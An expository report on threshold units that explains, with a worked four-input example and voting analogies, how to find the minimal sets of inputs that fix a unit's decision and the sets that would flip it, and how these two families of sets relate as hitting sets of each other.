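# Explaining a threshold unit's decision: signed weights, sufficient inputs and the input sets that flip it

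## What does a threshold unit compute?

A threshold unit is an artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Weights can be positive or negative, so some inputs raise the total and others lower it. Neural networks consist of many such units, today mostly in a form whose output varies gradually with the total. Circuit designers study the same object as a threshold gate, and game theorists study it as weighted voting, in which a motion passes if the votes for it meet a quota.

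The rule is simple enough that we can ask exactly which inputs were sufficient to force a particular decision, and which would have had to differ to reverse it. The answers are sets of inputs, and the weights and the threshold determine which sets qualify.

The threshold unit comes from theoretical neurophysiology. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described a nerve cell as an all-or-none device that fires when its excitation exceeds a threshold and no inhibitory synapse is active. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, instead let inhibition subtract from excitation, so a unit fires if their algebraic sum equals or exceeds the threshold.

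### The definition

Borowski and Choi (2023), in *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron*, define the unit for inputs that are themselves 0 or 1. Given inputs I1, …, In, weights w1, …, wn and a threshold T, the output is 1 exactly when

w1·I1 + w2·I2 + … + wn·In ≥ T.

A unit fires when it outputs 1 and is silent when it outputs 0. It fires even if the total only equals the threshold. McCulloch and Pitts required the excitation to exceed the threshold, but with whole-number weights this changes only the value of T, since exceeding 2 is the same as reaching 3.

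Neural-network software usually adds a constant b, the bias, to the weighted sum and compares the result with zero, instead of using an explicit threshold. Subtracting T from both sides of the inequality above shows that b = −T, so a bias is a threshold with its sign reversed, and a unit that is hard to fire has a strongly negative bias. Usage varies. *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neurons* (Kilic, Sima and Bruck, 2024) writes the test as w·X ≥ b and calls b the bias, although b is the threshold in that inequality.

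### A unit with four inputs

One of Borowski and Choi's examples is small enough to write out in full:

−4·I1 − 2·I2 + 3·I3 + 5·I4 ≥ 3.

Inputs I3 and I4 are excitatory (positive weights), while I1 and I2 are inhibitory (negative weights). The unit fires on six of the sixteen possible combinations of these four inputs.

| I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 | Weighted sum | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
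| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | C |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | |
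| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |

Each of the three labelled rows differs from the next by one input. At A = (0,0,1,1), the total is 8 and the unit fires. Switching I1 on turns A into B = (1,0,1,1) and lowers the total to 4, which is still enough for the unit to fire. Switching I3 off then turns B into C = (1,0,0,1), where the total is 1 and the unit does not fire.

The margin is the distance between the total and the threshold. It is 5 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. Because a tie counts as firing, a firing unit still fires if its total drops by the full margin, and a silent unit starts to fire if its total rises by exactly the margin. Two rows of the table, (0,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1), have a total of 3 and therefore a margin of zero, so both fire.

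The table describes the unit completely, but it doubles in length with every added input. Borowski and Choi also trained units on black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A table for one of these units would need 2^784 rows, or about 10^236, so anything useful about the unit has to be worked out directly from its weights and threshold.

### Removing the signs

Negative weights get in the way of reading the sum as a vote, and a line of algebra removes them. Write ¬I1 for the negation of I1, which is 1 when I1 is 0 and 0 when I1 is 1. Then I1 = 1 − ¬I1, and so

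−4·I1 = 4·¬I1 − 4 and −2·I2 = 2·¬I2 − 2.

Substituting both into the test leaves a constant of −6 on the left. Moving it to the right raises the threshold from 3 to 9:

4·¬I1 + 2·¬I2 + 3·I3 + 5·I4 ≥ 9.

Any negative weight can be made positive by replacing its input with that input's negation, dropping the minus sign from the weight, and raising the threshold by the weight's absolute value. This doesn't change the output in any row of the truth table. Programs that solve pseudo-Boolean problems (systems of linear inequalities over 0/1 variables) routinely use this step. *ParLS-PBO* (2024) describes the substitution, and *AutoPBO* (2025) assumes non-negative weights because every constraint can be converted to that form.

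The unit is now a vote among four voters who hold 4, 2, 3 and 5 votes, 14 in all, with a quota of 9. Input A gets all 14 votes, B gets 10 and C gets 7. The correspondence with voting theory is exact. *Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016) compares the two theories. In a "weighted game", the weights are non-negative, the quota is positive, and a coalition of voters wins if its weights total at least the quota. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) notes an important difference, which is that threshold functions can have negative weights. The substitution removes that difference for every unit whose output is not constant.

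After the change of form, an inhibitory input that is off counts as a vote for firing. At A, inputs I1 and I2 are both 0. They supply 6 of the 14 votes but add nothing to the signed sum of 8, which consists of 3 from I3 and 5 from I4. A reader who looks only at the signed sum will conclude that I1 and I2 had no part in the decision. The two totals differ because they start from different baselines. The signed sum starts from the input where everything is off, and the vote starts from the input least favourable to firing, (1,1,0,0), where the signed sum is −6. The second baseline is better for explaining what held the decision in place, because I1 could have been on, which would have lowered the total by 4.

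An input is supporting if its present value pushes the sum towards the unit's decision, and opposing otherwise.

| Input | Output | Supporting | Opposing | Votes for firing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fires | I1, I2, I3, I4 | none | 14 | 5 |
| B | fires | I2, I3, I4 | I1 | 10 | 1 |
| C | silent | I1, I3 | I2, I4 | 7 | 2 |

At C, 7 votes are for firing and 7 are against, and the unit is silent because it needs 9 votes to fire. Six votes against are enough to keep it silent, since they leave at most 8 in favour.

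Weights and a threshold can also represent a veto. On the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and the assent of all five permanent members (leaving abstentions aside). Freixas and colleagues represent this rule with a weight of 7 for each permanent member, a weight of 1 for each of the other ten, and a quota of 39. The weights total 45, so a resolution can lose at most 6 and still pass, and a single permanent member's "no" removes 7. The absolute inhibition of McCulloch and Pitts is likewise equivalent to a negative weight too large for the other inputs to offset. In the four-input unit, the highest total is 8 and the threshold is 3, so a weight of −6 on I1 would be a veto. Its actual weight is −4, so the unit can still fire with I1 on, as it does at B.

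Removing the signs leaves the unit's logic unchanged but can increase its area on a chip. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Advancing LUT-based Threshold Logic Synthesis with Enhanced Area Estimation*, estimate the area of a threshold gate by adding the absolute values of its weights and its threshold. One of their functions, "not a, and either b or not c", has weights 2, 1, 1 and threshold 3 in the unsigned form, for an area of 7. With signed weights −2, 1, −1, the threshold is 0 and the area is 4. By the same measure, the four-input unit has an area of 17 with its signs and 23 without them.

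### The lowest and highest possible sums

Some units never change their output, and finding them does not require a table. The weighted sum has its lowest value, L, when every input with a positive weight is off and every input with a negative weight is on, so L equals the sum of the negative weights. The reverse setting gives the highest value, U, which equals the sum of the positive weights. For the four-input unit, L = −4 − 2 = −6 and U = 3 + 5 = 8.

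Two tests follow:

- The unit always fires exactly when L ≥ T. If the lowest total reaches the threshold, every total does. Conversely, a unit that always fires must fire at the setting that produces L, so L must reach T.
- The unit never fires exactly when U < T. If the highest total falls short, every total does, and a unit that never fires is silent even at the setting that produces U.

The second inequality has to be strict (U < T). Borowski and Choi print it as U ≤ T, which conflicts with their own definition. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2 has U = T = 2, and it fires when both inputs are on. Their worked example correctly notes that a total equal to the threshold still passes. The pseudo-Boolean literature also uses the strict version. *New Hybrid Heuristics for Pseudo-Boolean Propagation* (2025) defines the "slack" of a constraint as the highest reachable sum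 minus the threshold, and a constraint cannot be satisfied when its slack is negative. The slack of the four-input unit is 8 − 3 = 5.

Since −6 < 3 ≤ 8, this unit passes neither test, and its output depends on its inputs. The tests become more informative once some inputs are known, because the remaining inputs form a smaller threshold unit with its own L and U. The range also explains the quota found above. We count votes for firing up from the lowest sum, L, so the quota is T − L = 3 − (−6) = 9, and the total number of votes is U − L = 14.

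### One direction per input

Switching on one input while leaving the others alone changes the weighted sum by exactly that input's weight. If the weight is positive, the sum rises, so a silent unit may start to fire but a firing unit cannot stop. If the weight is negative, only the opposite change is possible. The table shows this for I1. Eight pairs of rows differ only in I1, and switching it on changes the output from 1 to 0 in four pairs and leaves it unchanged in the other four.

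Functions with this property are called unate. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023) defines them as the functions that have a logical formula in which no variable appears both plain and negated. Given the decision, this property lets us label an input "supporting" or "opposing" from the sign of its weight and its present value, whatever the values of the other inputs.

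Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, lacks the property, and no threshold unit can compute it. Switching the first input on raises the output from 0 to 1 when the second is off but lowers it from 1 to 0 when the second is on, so the first input's weight would have to be both positive and negative. The inequalities lead to the same contradiction. The unit must output 0 with both inputs off, so T > 0. It must fire on each input alone, so w1 ≥ T and w2 ≥ T. Then w1 + w2 ≥ 2T > T, so the unit fires with both inputs on, when it should output 0.

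Kilic and colleagues represent a function geometrically, using labelled points called anchors, and give each input the label of its nearest anchor. Two anchors are enough for any threshold function that is not constant, because the points equally far from both form a flat boundary, as do the points where the weighted sum equals T. Exclusive-or needs three anchors, which can be placed at (0,0), (½,½) and (1,1).

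In a threshold function, each input pushes the output in only one direction, but not every function with this property is a threshold function. Freixas and colleagues describe a family of two parents, Ann and Bob, and two children, Claire and Dylan, who accept a plan if at least one parent and at least one child agree. A "yes" never counts against a plan, so the rule is unate, but no weights produce it. Ann and Claire are enough to accept a plan, and so are Bob and Dylan, so the four weights must total at least twice the quota. But the two parents alone are not enough, and neither are the two children, so the four weights must also total less than twice the quota. Rushdi and Rushdi's example, "X1 and X2, or X3 and X4", is not a threshold function for the same reason.

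## Which inputs are enough to fix the decision?

At A = (0,0,1,1), the four-input unit fires with a total of 8. If we keep I1 off and I4 on and let I2 and I3 take any values, the lowest possible total is 5 − 2 = 3, when I2 is on and I3 is off. That total still reaches the threshold, so the values of I1 and I4 are enough to fix the decision.

A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at their present values guarantees the same decision under every completion. A completion is any way of filling in the inputs outside the set. At A, the set {1,4} (short for I1 and I4) is sufficient. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11pt, regardless of everything else about it. Page count and font size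 are a sufficient set for that rejection.

The set of all inputs is always sufficient, and adding inputs to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so a sufficient set can contain many unnecessary inputs. A sufficient set is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer members. Every smallest set is minimal, but some minimal sets are larger. At A, {2,3,4} is minimal, although {1,4} is also sufficient and has one fewer member.

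### The names in the literature

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced minimal sufficient sets as "prime-implicant explanations", or PI-explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same sets through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation (here, the decision) back to hypotheses that would entail it (here, the input values), hence the name "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons", to go with the "necessary" and "complete" reasons they also defined. All three names are still used, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats them as equivalent.

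Shih and colleagues and Darwiche and Hirth require a sufficient reason to be minimal, but Barceló and colleagues use the term for any set of inputs that fixes the output. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) also uses the broader definition, then relaxes the guarantee to a high probability because strict sets are often too long to be useful. In this report, a sufficient set need not be minimal.

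### The gap that a set has to close

To test whether a set S is enough to fix the decision, we only need to check the worst completion, which is the one that pushes the sum furthest towards the opposite decision.

Take a firing unit and start from L, the lowest possible sum, where every input has the value least favourable to firing. Now give the members of S their present values and leave the other inputs where they are. Each supporting member raises the sum by its absolute weight. An opposing member already has its least favourable value, so it changes nothing. Write W(S) for the total absolute weight of the supporting members of S. The lowest sum that S allows is L + W(S), and S is sufficient exactly when this reaches the threshold:

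W(S) ≥ T − L.

For the four-input unit, T − L is 9, the quota of the vote described earlier. This number is the same for every combination of input values that makes the unit fire, and only the list of supporting inputs changes.

For a silent unit, the worst completion gives the highest sum that S allows, U − W(S). This has to stay below the threshold, so the test is

W(S) > U − T.

In the example, U − T is 5, the slack found earlier. The inequality is strict because the unit fires on a tie. At (1,1,0,0), where the unit is silent, the set {2,3} has a total weight of exactly 5, so it is not enough to fix the decision. With I2 on and I3 off, the input can still be (0,1,0,1), where the sum is 3 and the unit fires.

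| Input | Output | Supporting inputs (weights) | Total needed | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fires | I1 (4), I2 (2), I3 (3), I4 (5) | at least 9 | {1,4}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} |
| B | fires | I2 (2), I3 (3), I4 (5) | at least 9 | {2,3,4} |
| C | silent | I1 (4), I3 (3) | more than 5 | {1,3} |

I3 and I4, the two inputs that are on at A, are not sufficient to guarantee that the unit fires. Their weights total 8, but if I1 and I2 are also on, the sum falls to 2 and the unit does not fire.

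The last column contains no opposing inputs because a minimal sufficient set never includes one. An opposing input adds nothing to W(S), so a sufficient set stays sufficient without it. At B, for example, I1 is on and lowers the sum by 4. The set {1,2,3,4} is sufficient, and releasing I1 cannot lower the sum further, so {2,3,4} is also sufficient. Minimal sets exclude inputs with weight zero for the same reason. Borowski and Choi prove the result for opposing inputs by treating positive and negative weights separately.

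Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, put the sorting into supporting and opposing inputs in one formula. The score of input i is

s = w · (2x − 1) · (2y − 1),

where w is its weight, x its present value and y the unit's output. Each bracket is +1 or −1. A positive score means that the input helps the decision and a negative score that it hurts. At C, where y = 0, the four scores are 4, −2, 3 and −5, so I1 and I3 are the supporting inputs.

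### Free inputs and switched-off inputs

Requiring the decision to hold with an input left free is stricter than requiring it to hold with that input off. Shih and colleagues also defined a "minimum-cardinality explanation", which for a positive decision keeps as few of the active inputs on as possible and switches the other active ones off, while inputs that were already off stay off. At A there are two such explanations, I3 alone and I4 alone, because the unit fires at both (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). Neither input is sufficient by itself, because with I3 on and I4 off the unit fires only if I1 and I2 are both off, and with I4 on and I3 off it fires only if I1 is off.

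The minimum-cardinality explanation also depends on how we write the unit. After we remove the signs, an inhibitory input that is off counts as active, and A then has a single minimum-cardinality explanation, {1,4}. The sufficient sets are the same in both forms. Shih and colleagues prove that for monotone classifiers, where switching an input on never turns a yes into a no, the minimum-cardinality explanations are exactly the shortest PI-explanations. This applies to the unit once the signs are removed, because a unit without negative weights is monotone.

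The difference can be large in practice. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell Republicans from Democrats by 16 votes in the US House of Representatives. A naive Bayes classifier adds up one number per vote, so it is a threshold unit. One Republican had voted yes seven times, and the classifier would still have labelled him a Republican if four of those votes had been no, leaving only three yes-votes. But the smallest sufficient sets for the same decision have nine votes, and one of them has four yes-votes and five no-votes. The decision has 30 minimal sufficient sets.

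In a threshold unit that Borowski and Choi trained on the same voting records, three votes can be enough to fix the label "Democrat" and five can be enough to fix "Republican". A short sufficient set exists only if a few large weights can together close the gap, so two classifiers for the same task can need explanations of very different lengths.

### Finding a smallest set

One way to find a minimal set is to start with all the inputs and go through them in turn, removing each one if the remaining inputs are still sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues use this procedure, which takes one test per input, for any model that a constraint solver can represent, including neural networks. The result depends on the order in which the inputs are tried. At A, trying I1 first gives {2,3,4}, trying I4 first gives {1,2,3}, and trying I2 and then I3 gives {1,4}. All three sets are minimal, but {1,4} is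 the smallest.

For a threshold unit we can go straight to a smallest set. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, sort the inputs by how much of the gap each one closes, which for a supporting input is its absolute weight. They then take inputs from the top of the list until the gap is closed:

- At A, the first input is I4 with 5 and the second is I1 with 4. The total is 9, which is enough, so the set is {1,4}.
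- At B, I4 and I3 give 8, which is not enough, and I2 brings the total to 10. The set is {2,3,4}.
- At C, I1 gives 4, which does not exceed 5, and I3 brings the total to 7. The set is {1,3}.

Greedy methods often miss the best answer, so this one needs a proof. If a sufficient set with k supporting members leaves out one of the k heaviest supporting inputs, at least one of those members must come from outside the top k. Swapping the two keeps the set the same size and does not lower its total weight, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeating the swap produces the set of the k heaviest supporting inputs. Therefore, if any set of k inputs is sufficient, the k heaviest supporting inputs are too. The greedy method stops at the first k for which the k heaviest are sufficient, so no smaller set is sufficient.

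Barceló and colleagues prove the result for perceptrons with the same kind of exchange. Because they keep the original signs, they have to check each combination of weights and input values separately. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this by working with how much of the gap each input closes, an amount that is never negative.

Taking the heaviest inputs first gives a smallest sufficient set because every input counts equally toward the set's size, so a heavier input is never a worse choice than a lighter one. If inputs counted differently, the task would become a knapsack problem, in which each item has a size and a value and we want the collection with the smallest total size whose value reaches a target. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, because size has to be traded against value. For example, suppose I4 counted as 10 and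 each of the other inputs counted as 1. At A, the heaviest-first set {1,4} would then have size 11, while {1,2,3} would have size 3.

With equal costs, sorting takes most of the time, and the method needs on the order of n log n steps for n inputs. The method also works for a classifier that can decline to answer. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) considers linear models that reject any score between two thresholds. To explain a positive answer, the method measures the gap to the upper threshold, and the greedy choice is still optimal.

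### One decision and the whole function

A sufficient set belongs to a particular input. We can also ask which combinations of values force the unit to fire, without starting from any input. A minimal combination of this kind is a prime implicant, and the four-input unit has three:

- I1 off and I4 on
- I1 off, I2 off and I3 on
- I2 off, I3 on and I4 on

The unit fires exactly when at least one of these combinations is present. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes prime implicants as global, because they depend only on the classifier, and abductive explanations as local, because they must also match the case being explained. The minimal sufficient sets at a firing input are therefore the prime implicants that the input satisfies. B has I1 on, which rules out the first two combinations and leaves {2,3,4}.

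A satisfies all three, so the local and global lists are the same for A. A prime implicant of a threshold unit never includes a value unfavourable to firing, because we could drop that value and the remaining values would still force the unit to fire. A has every favourable value, so it satisfies every prime implicant. No input does this for exclusive-or, because its prime implicants are "first on, second off" and "first off, second on", which contradict each other.

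The minimal sets of input values that guarantee the unit stays silent are the prime implicants of the negated function. There are five: (I1 on, I2 on), (I1 on, I3 off), (I1 on, I4 off), (I2 on, I4 off) and (I3 off, I4 off). All five hold at (1,1,0,0), the input least favourable to firing. C satisfies only (I1 on, I3 off).

Shih and colleagues list the PI-explanations for all 16 inputs of a small college-admissions classifier, which uses work experience, first-time application, the entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four in their favour has three PI-explanations: experience and grades; experience, first-time application and exam; and first-time application, exam and grades. These match the three sets at A if experience corresponds to I1 off, first-time application to I2 off, the exam to I3 on and grades to I4 on. The two classifiers have different weights but compute the same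 function.

Darwiche and Hirth show that every decision has at least one minimal sufficient set, and that two input patterns sharing such a set must receive the same decision. They use the word "because" only for decisions with exactly one such set. So the unit fires at B because I2 is off and I3 and I4 are on. The decision at A has three such sets, so none of them qualifies. The complete reason at A is that at least one of the three combinations holds, which describes the entire function.

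### Inputs with several values or a range

Marques-Silva and colleagues extend the test to inputs that can take values other than 0 and 1. For a firing unit, they subtract the least an input could contribute to the sum from what it contributes at its present value. The difference is how much of the gap the input closes. With 0/1 inputs, this is the absolute weight of a supporting input and zero for an opposing one, as before.

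Their example is a naive Bayes classifier that guesses from four radio stations whether a listener is young or older. The contribution of each answer is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that answer among young listeners divided by its probability among older ones. A constant of −2.19 reflects the fact that only 10% of listeners are young. The classifier answers "young" if the sum is above zero. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4:

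| Station | Answer | Contribution | Lowest possible | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | likes | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.43 |
| 2 | dislikes | 2.95 | −2.95 | 5.90 |
| 3 | likes | −2.83 | −2.83 | 0 |
| 4 | dislikes | 1.17 | −1.32 | 2.49 |

The sum is 2.56, so the answer is "young". With no inputs fixed, the lowest possible sum is −12.26. A sufficient set has to raise this by more than 12.26, because a sum of exactly zero means "older" in this classifier. Fixing stations 1 and 2 raises it by 12.33, to 0.07. They are the only minimal sufficient set, since every sufficient set includes both. Liking station 3 is evidence against "young", so fixing that input doesn't raise the lowest possible sum.

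An input with three or more possible values need not be simply supporting or opposing, because the same value can help to fix either decision. Suppose a question has three possible answers, which contribute 3, 1 and −2, and the present answer contributes 1. If the unit fires, holding that answer fixed reduces the gap by 3, because the contribution could otherwise have been −2. If the unit is silent, holding it fixed reduces the gap by 2, because the contribution could otherwise have been 3.

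For an input that ranges over real numbers between two bounds, the least favourable value is the lower bound if the weight is positive and the upper bound if it is negative. An input with weight w and present value a closes w · (a − lower bound) of the gap in the first case and w · (a − upper bound) in the second. Suppose I4 in the four-input unit can take any value from 0 to 1, and its value in A is changed to 0.9. The unit still fires, with a total of 7.5, but I4 now closes 4.5 of the gap instead of 5. The pair {1,4} reaches only 8.5 and is no longer sufficient, so the minimal sufficient sets are the four sets of three inputs. Because I4's weight is positive, a sufficient set that contains it guarantees the decision for every value of I4 from 0.9 to 1.

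## Which inputs have to change to flip the decision?

At A = (0,0,1,1), the values of I1 and I4 are enough to make the four-input unit fire. Changing the same two inputs can also stop it from firing. Switching I1 on and I4 off, with I2 and I3 unchanged, lowers the total from 8 to −1.

A set of inputs is a flip set if we can reverse the decision by changing some or all of its members and leaving every other input alone. "Minimal" and "smallest" mean the same as they do for sufficient sets. Adding inputs to a flip set always gives another flip set, since we can leave the added inputs unchanged. At B = (1,0,1,1), switching I2 on stops the unit from firing. Switching I1 off as well would make it fire again, but {1,2} is still a flip set because we can change I2 alone. In a minimal flip set, every member has to change to reverse the decision.

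A sufficient set explains why the unit made its decision, and a flip set explains why it did not make the other one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) make this distinction in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* and call minimal flip sets "contrastive explanations". In the hypothetical journal of Barceló and colleagues, the editor could tell the author that a better motivation and at least two fewer formulas would have been enough to get the paper accepted. Barceló and colleagues call the search for a smallest flip set "minimum change required". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* lists "necessary reasons" as another name for minimal flip sets. The more common term "counterfactual explanation" often refers to one complete altered input, and the flip set is then the set of inputs whose values were changed.

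### Using up the margin

Changing a supporting input moves the sum towards the other decision by that input's absolute weight, and changing an opposing input moves it the other way. The best use of a set S is therefore to change its supporting members and leave its opposing members alone. This moves the sum by W(S), the total absolute weight of the supporting members, so the test is as follows:

- If the unit fires, S is a flip set exactly when W(S) is greater than the margin.
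- If the unit is silent, S is a flip set exactly when W(S) is at least the margin.

The tests differ because the unit fires on a tie.

| Input | Margin | Supporting inputs (weights) | Total needed | Minimal flip sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | I1 (4), I2 (2), I3 (3), I4 (5) | more than 5 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} |
| B | 1 | I2 (2), I3 (3), I4 (5) | more than 1 | {2}, {3}, {4} |
| C | 2 | I1 (4), I3 (3) | at least 2 | {1}, {3} |

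At A, no single input can flip the decision. I4 comes closest, but switching it off only lowers the total by 5, to exactly 3, where the unit still fires. The only pair that fails to flip the decision is {2,3}, which also lowers the total to 3. B differs from A only in I1, but its margin is 1 instead of 5, so changing any one of the three supporting inputs flips the decision.

A larger margin also tends to make the smallest sufficient set smaller, while it makes the smallest flip set larger. At a firing input, the supporting inputs together hold the quota of 9 votes plus the margin. When the margin is large, a few of these inputs may be enough to meet the quota, but a flip set has to remove many votes. When the margin is smaller than every supporting weight, each supporting input is a flip set by itself, so a sufficient set has to include all of them. From A to B, the smallest flip set shrinks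 from two inputs to one, and the smallest sufficient set grows from two inputs to three.

The Security Council is a larger example. A resolution that all fifteen members support has a margin of 6, so it can be defeated if one permanent member or seven non-permanent members switch to "no". If only four non-permanent members had joined the five permanent members in voting yes, the margin would be zero and any one of the nine supporters could defeat the resolution by switching.

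To find a smallest flip set, Barceló and colleagues add supporting inputs in decreasing order of absolute weight until their total passes the test. The exchange argument for sufficient sets also proves that this method works. This gives I4 and then I1 at A, only I4 at B, and only I1 at C. The same sorted list also gives a smallest sufficient set. At B, the running totals are 5, 8 and 10, so the first input is enough to exceed the margin of 1 and flip the decision, while the first three are needed to reach the quota of 9 and form a sufficient set.

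*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends the method to models that add up one function per input, ranking the inputs by how far each could move the sum. If each input has only a few possible values, we can find this distance by trying them all. If each function is a neural network over a continuous range, finding its extreme value is hard, and finding a smallest flip set becomes NP-complete.

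In the naive Bayes classifier that guesses a listener's age from four radio stations, the listener's sum was 2.56, and a sum of zero or less means "older". Changing the answer for station 1 lowers the sum by 6.43, and changing the answer for station 2 lowers it by 5.90, so each station is a flip set on its own. Changing the answer for station 4 lowers the sum by only 2.49, to 0.07, so the decision stays "young".

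### Each family determines the other

The minimal sufficient set for that listener is {1,2}, and the minimal flip sets are {1} and {2}. A "hitting set" of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal flip sets are always the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa.

The proof uses the fact that a set is a flip set exactly when the inputs outside it are not sufficient. Both conditions mean that some change to the set's members, with all other inputs held fixed, reverses the decision.

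Suppose first that F is a flip set and X is a sufficient set. If they shared no input, we could reverse the decision by changing the inputs in F without changing any input in X. But fixing the inputs in X guarantees the decision, so F and X must share at least one input.

Now suppose that F is not a flip set. Then the inputs outside F are sufficient, so they include a minimal sufficient set that contains no input from F. Any set that shares an input with every minimal sufficient set must therefore be a flip set. So the flip sets are exactly the hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and the minimal flip sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with the two kinds of set exchanged shows that the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flip sets.

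At A, every minimal flip set overlaps with every minimal sufficient set:

| Minimal flip set | Shared with {1,4} | Shared with {1,2,3} | Shared with {2,3,4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| {1,4} | 1, 4 | 1 | 4 |
| {2,4} | 4 | 2 | 2, 4 |
| {3,4} | 4 | 3 | 3, 4 |

The pair {2,3} cannot flip the decision because it shares no input with the sufficient set {1,4}. Likewise, {1,2} is not sufficient because it shares no input with the flip set {3,4}.

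Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. They get a contradiction by combining the input values with the statement that the model made some other decision. A minimal sufficient set is a minimal group of values that produces the contradiction, and a minimal flip set is a minimal group whose removal resolves it. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves a version of the result directly. It first shows that a hitting set of one family is an explanation of the other kind, then that minimality carries over.

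Neither argument uses weights, so the relationship isn't limited to threshold units. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) checks it on a short list of if-then rules, where the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {3} and the minimal flip sets are {1,3} and {2,3}. When there are more than two possible outputs, the relationship covers changing the output to any different one, but not changing it to one chosen output.

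An input therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flip set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states this for classifiers in general. Suppose an input i is in a minimal sufficient set X. Without i, the rest of X is not sufficient, so i together with all the inputs outside X forms a flip set. This flip set contains a minimal one, which must include i because every flip set overlaps with X and i is the only member of X in the larger set. The same argument, with sufficient sets and flip sets swapped, proves the converse.

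At A, all four inputs appear in both families. At B, I1 appears in neither, and at C, I2 and I4 appear in neither. These missing inputs are the opposing ones, but a supporting input can also be missing from both families. Station 4 supports the answer "young" but is in no minimal set of either kind, because its contribution never changes whether a set is sufficient or whether it flips the decision.

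Ignatiev and colleagues also note that an input forms a flip set by itself exactly when it occurs in every minimal sufficient set. B has one minimal sufficient set, {2,3,4}, so inputs 2, 3 and 4 can each flip its decision alone. A's three minimal sufficient sets have no member in common, so no single input can flip A's decision.

Flip sets tend to be shorter than sufficient sets in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues listed both kinds for every prediction of tree-based classifiers on six datasets. Minimal flip sets averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 inputs, depending on the dataset, and minimal sufficient sets between 1.9 and 7.5. On every dataset the flip sets were shorter but more numerous. The researchers suggest that people may find flip sets easier to interpret because they are shorter.

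Short flip sets can also show that a classifier relies on a shortcut. In another experiment, the same authors trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, changing a single edge pixel could flip the label to "fake". The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edges of its images, and the classifier had learned to detect them.

### Changing an input or removing it

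So far, a change could switch an input on or off. Some methods only allow removal, which sets an input to zero. The answers for the four-input unit are then different:

| Input | Minimal flip sets if any input can change | Minimal flip sets if inputs can only go to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} | {3,4} |
| B | {2}, {3}, {4} | {3}, {4} |
| C | {1}, {3} | {1} |

I1 and I2 are already off at A, so we cannot remove them, and the explanation does not include their lack of inhibition. But switching both on would turn the unit off, even with I3 and I4 unchanged.

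The hitting-set relationship still holds if we apply the same restriction to the sufficient sets. The minimal sufficient sets at A are then {3} and {4}, which are also its two minimum-cardinality explanations. The only minimal set that overlaps with both is {3,4}.

Like those explanations, the result of removing inputs depends on how we write the unit. If we rewrite it with no negative weights, removing ¬I1 means switching I1 on, and we get all five flip sets again.

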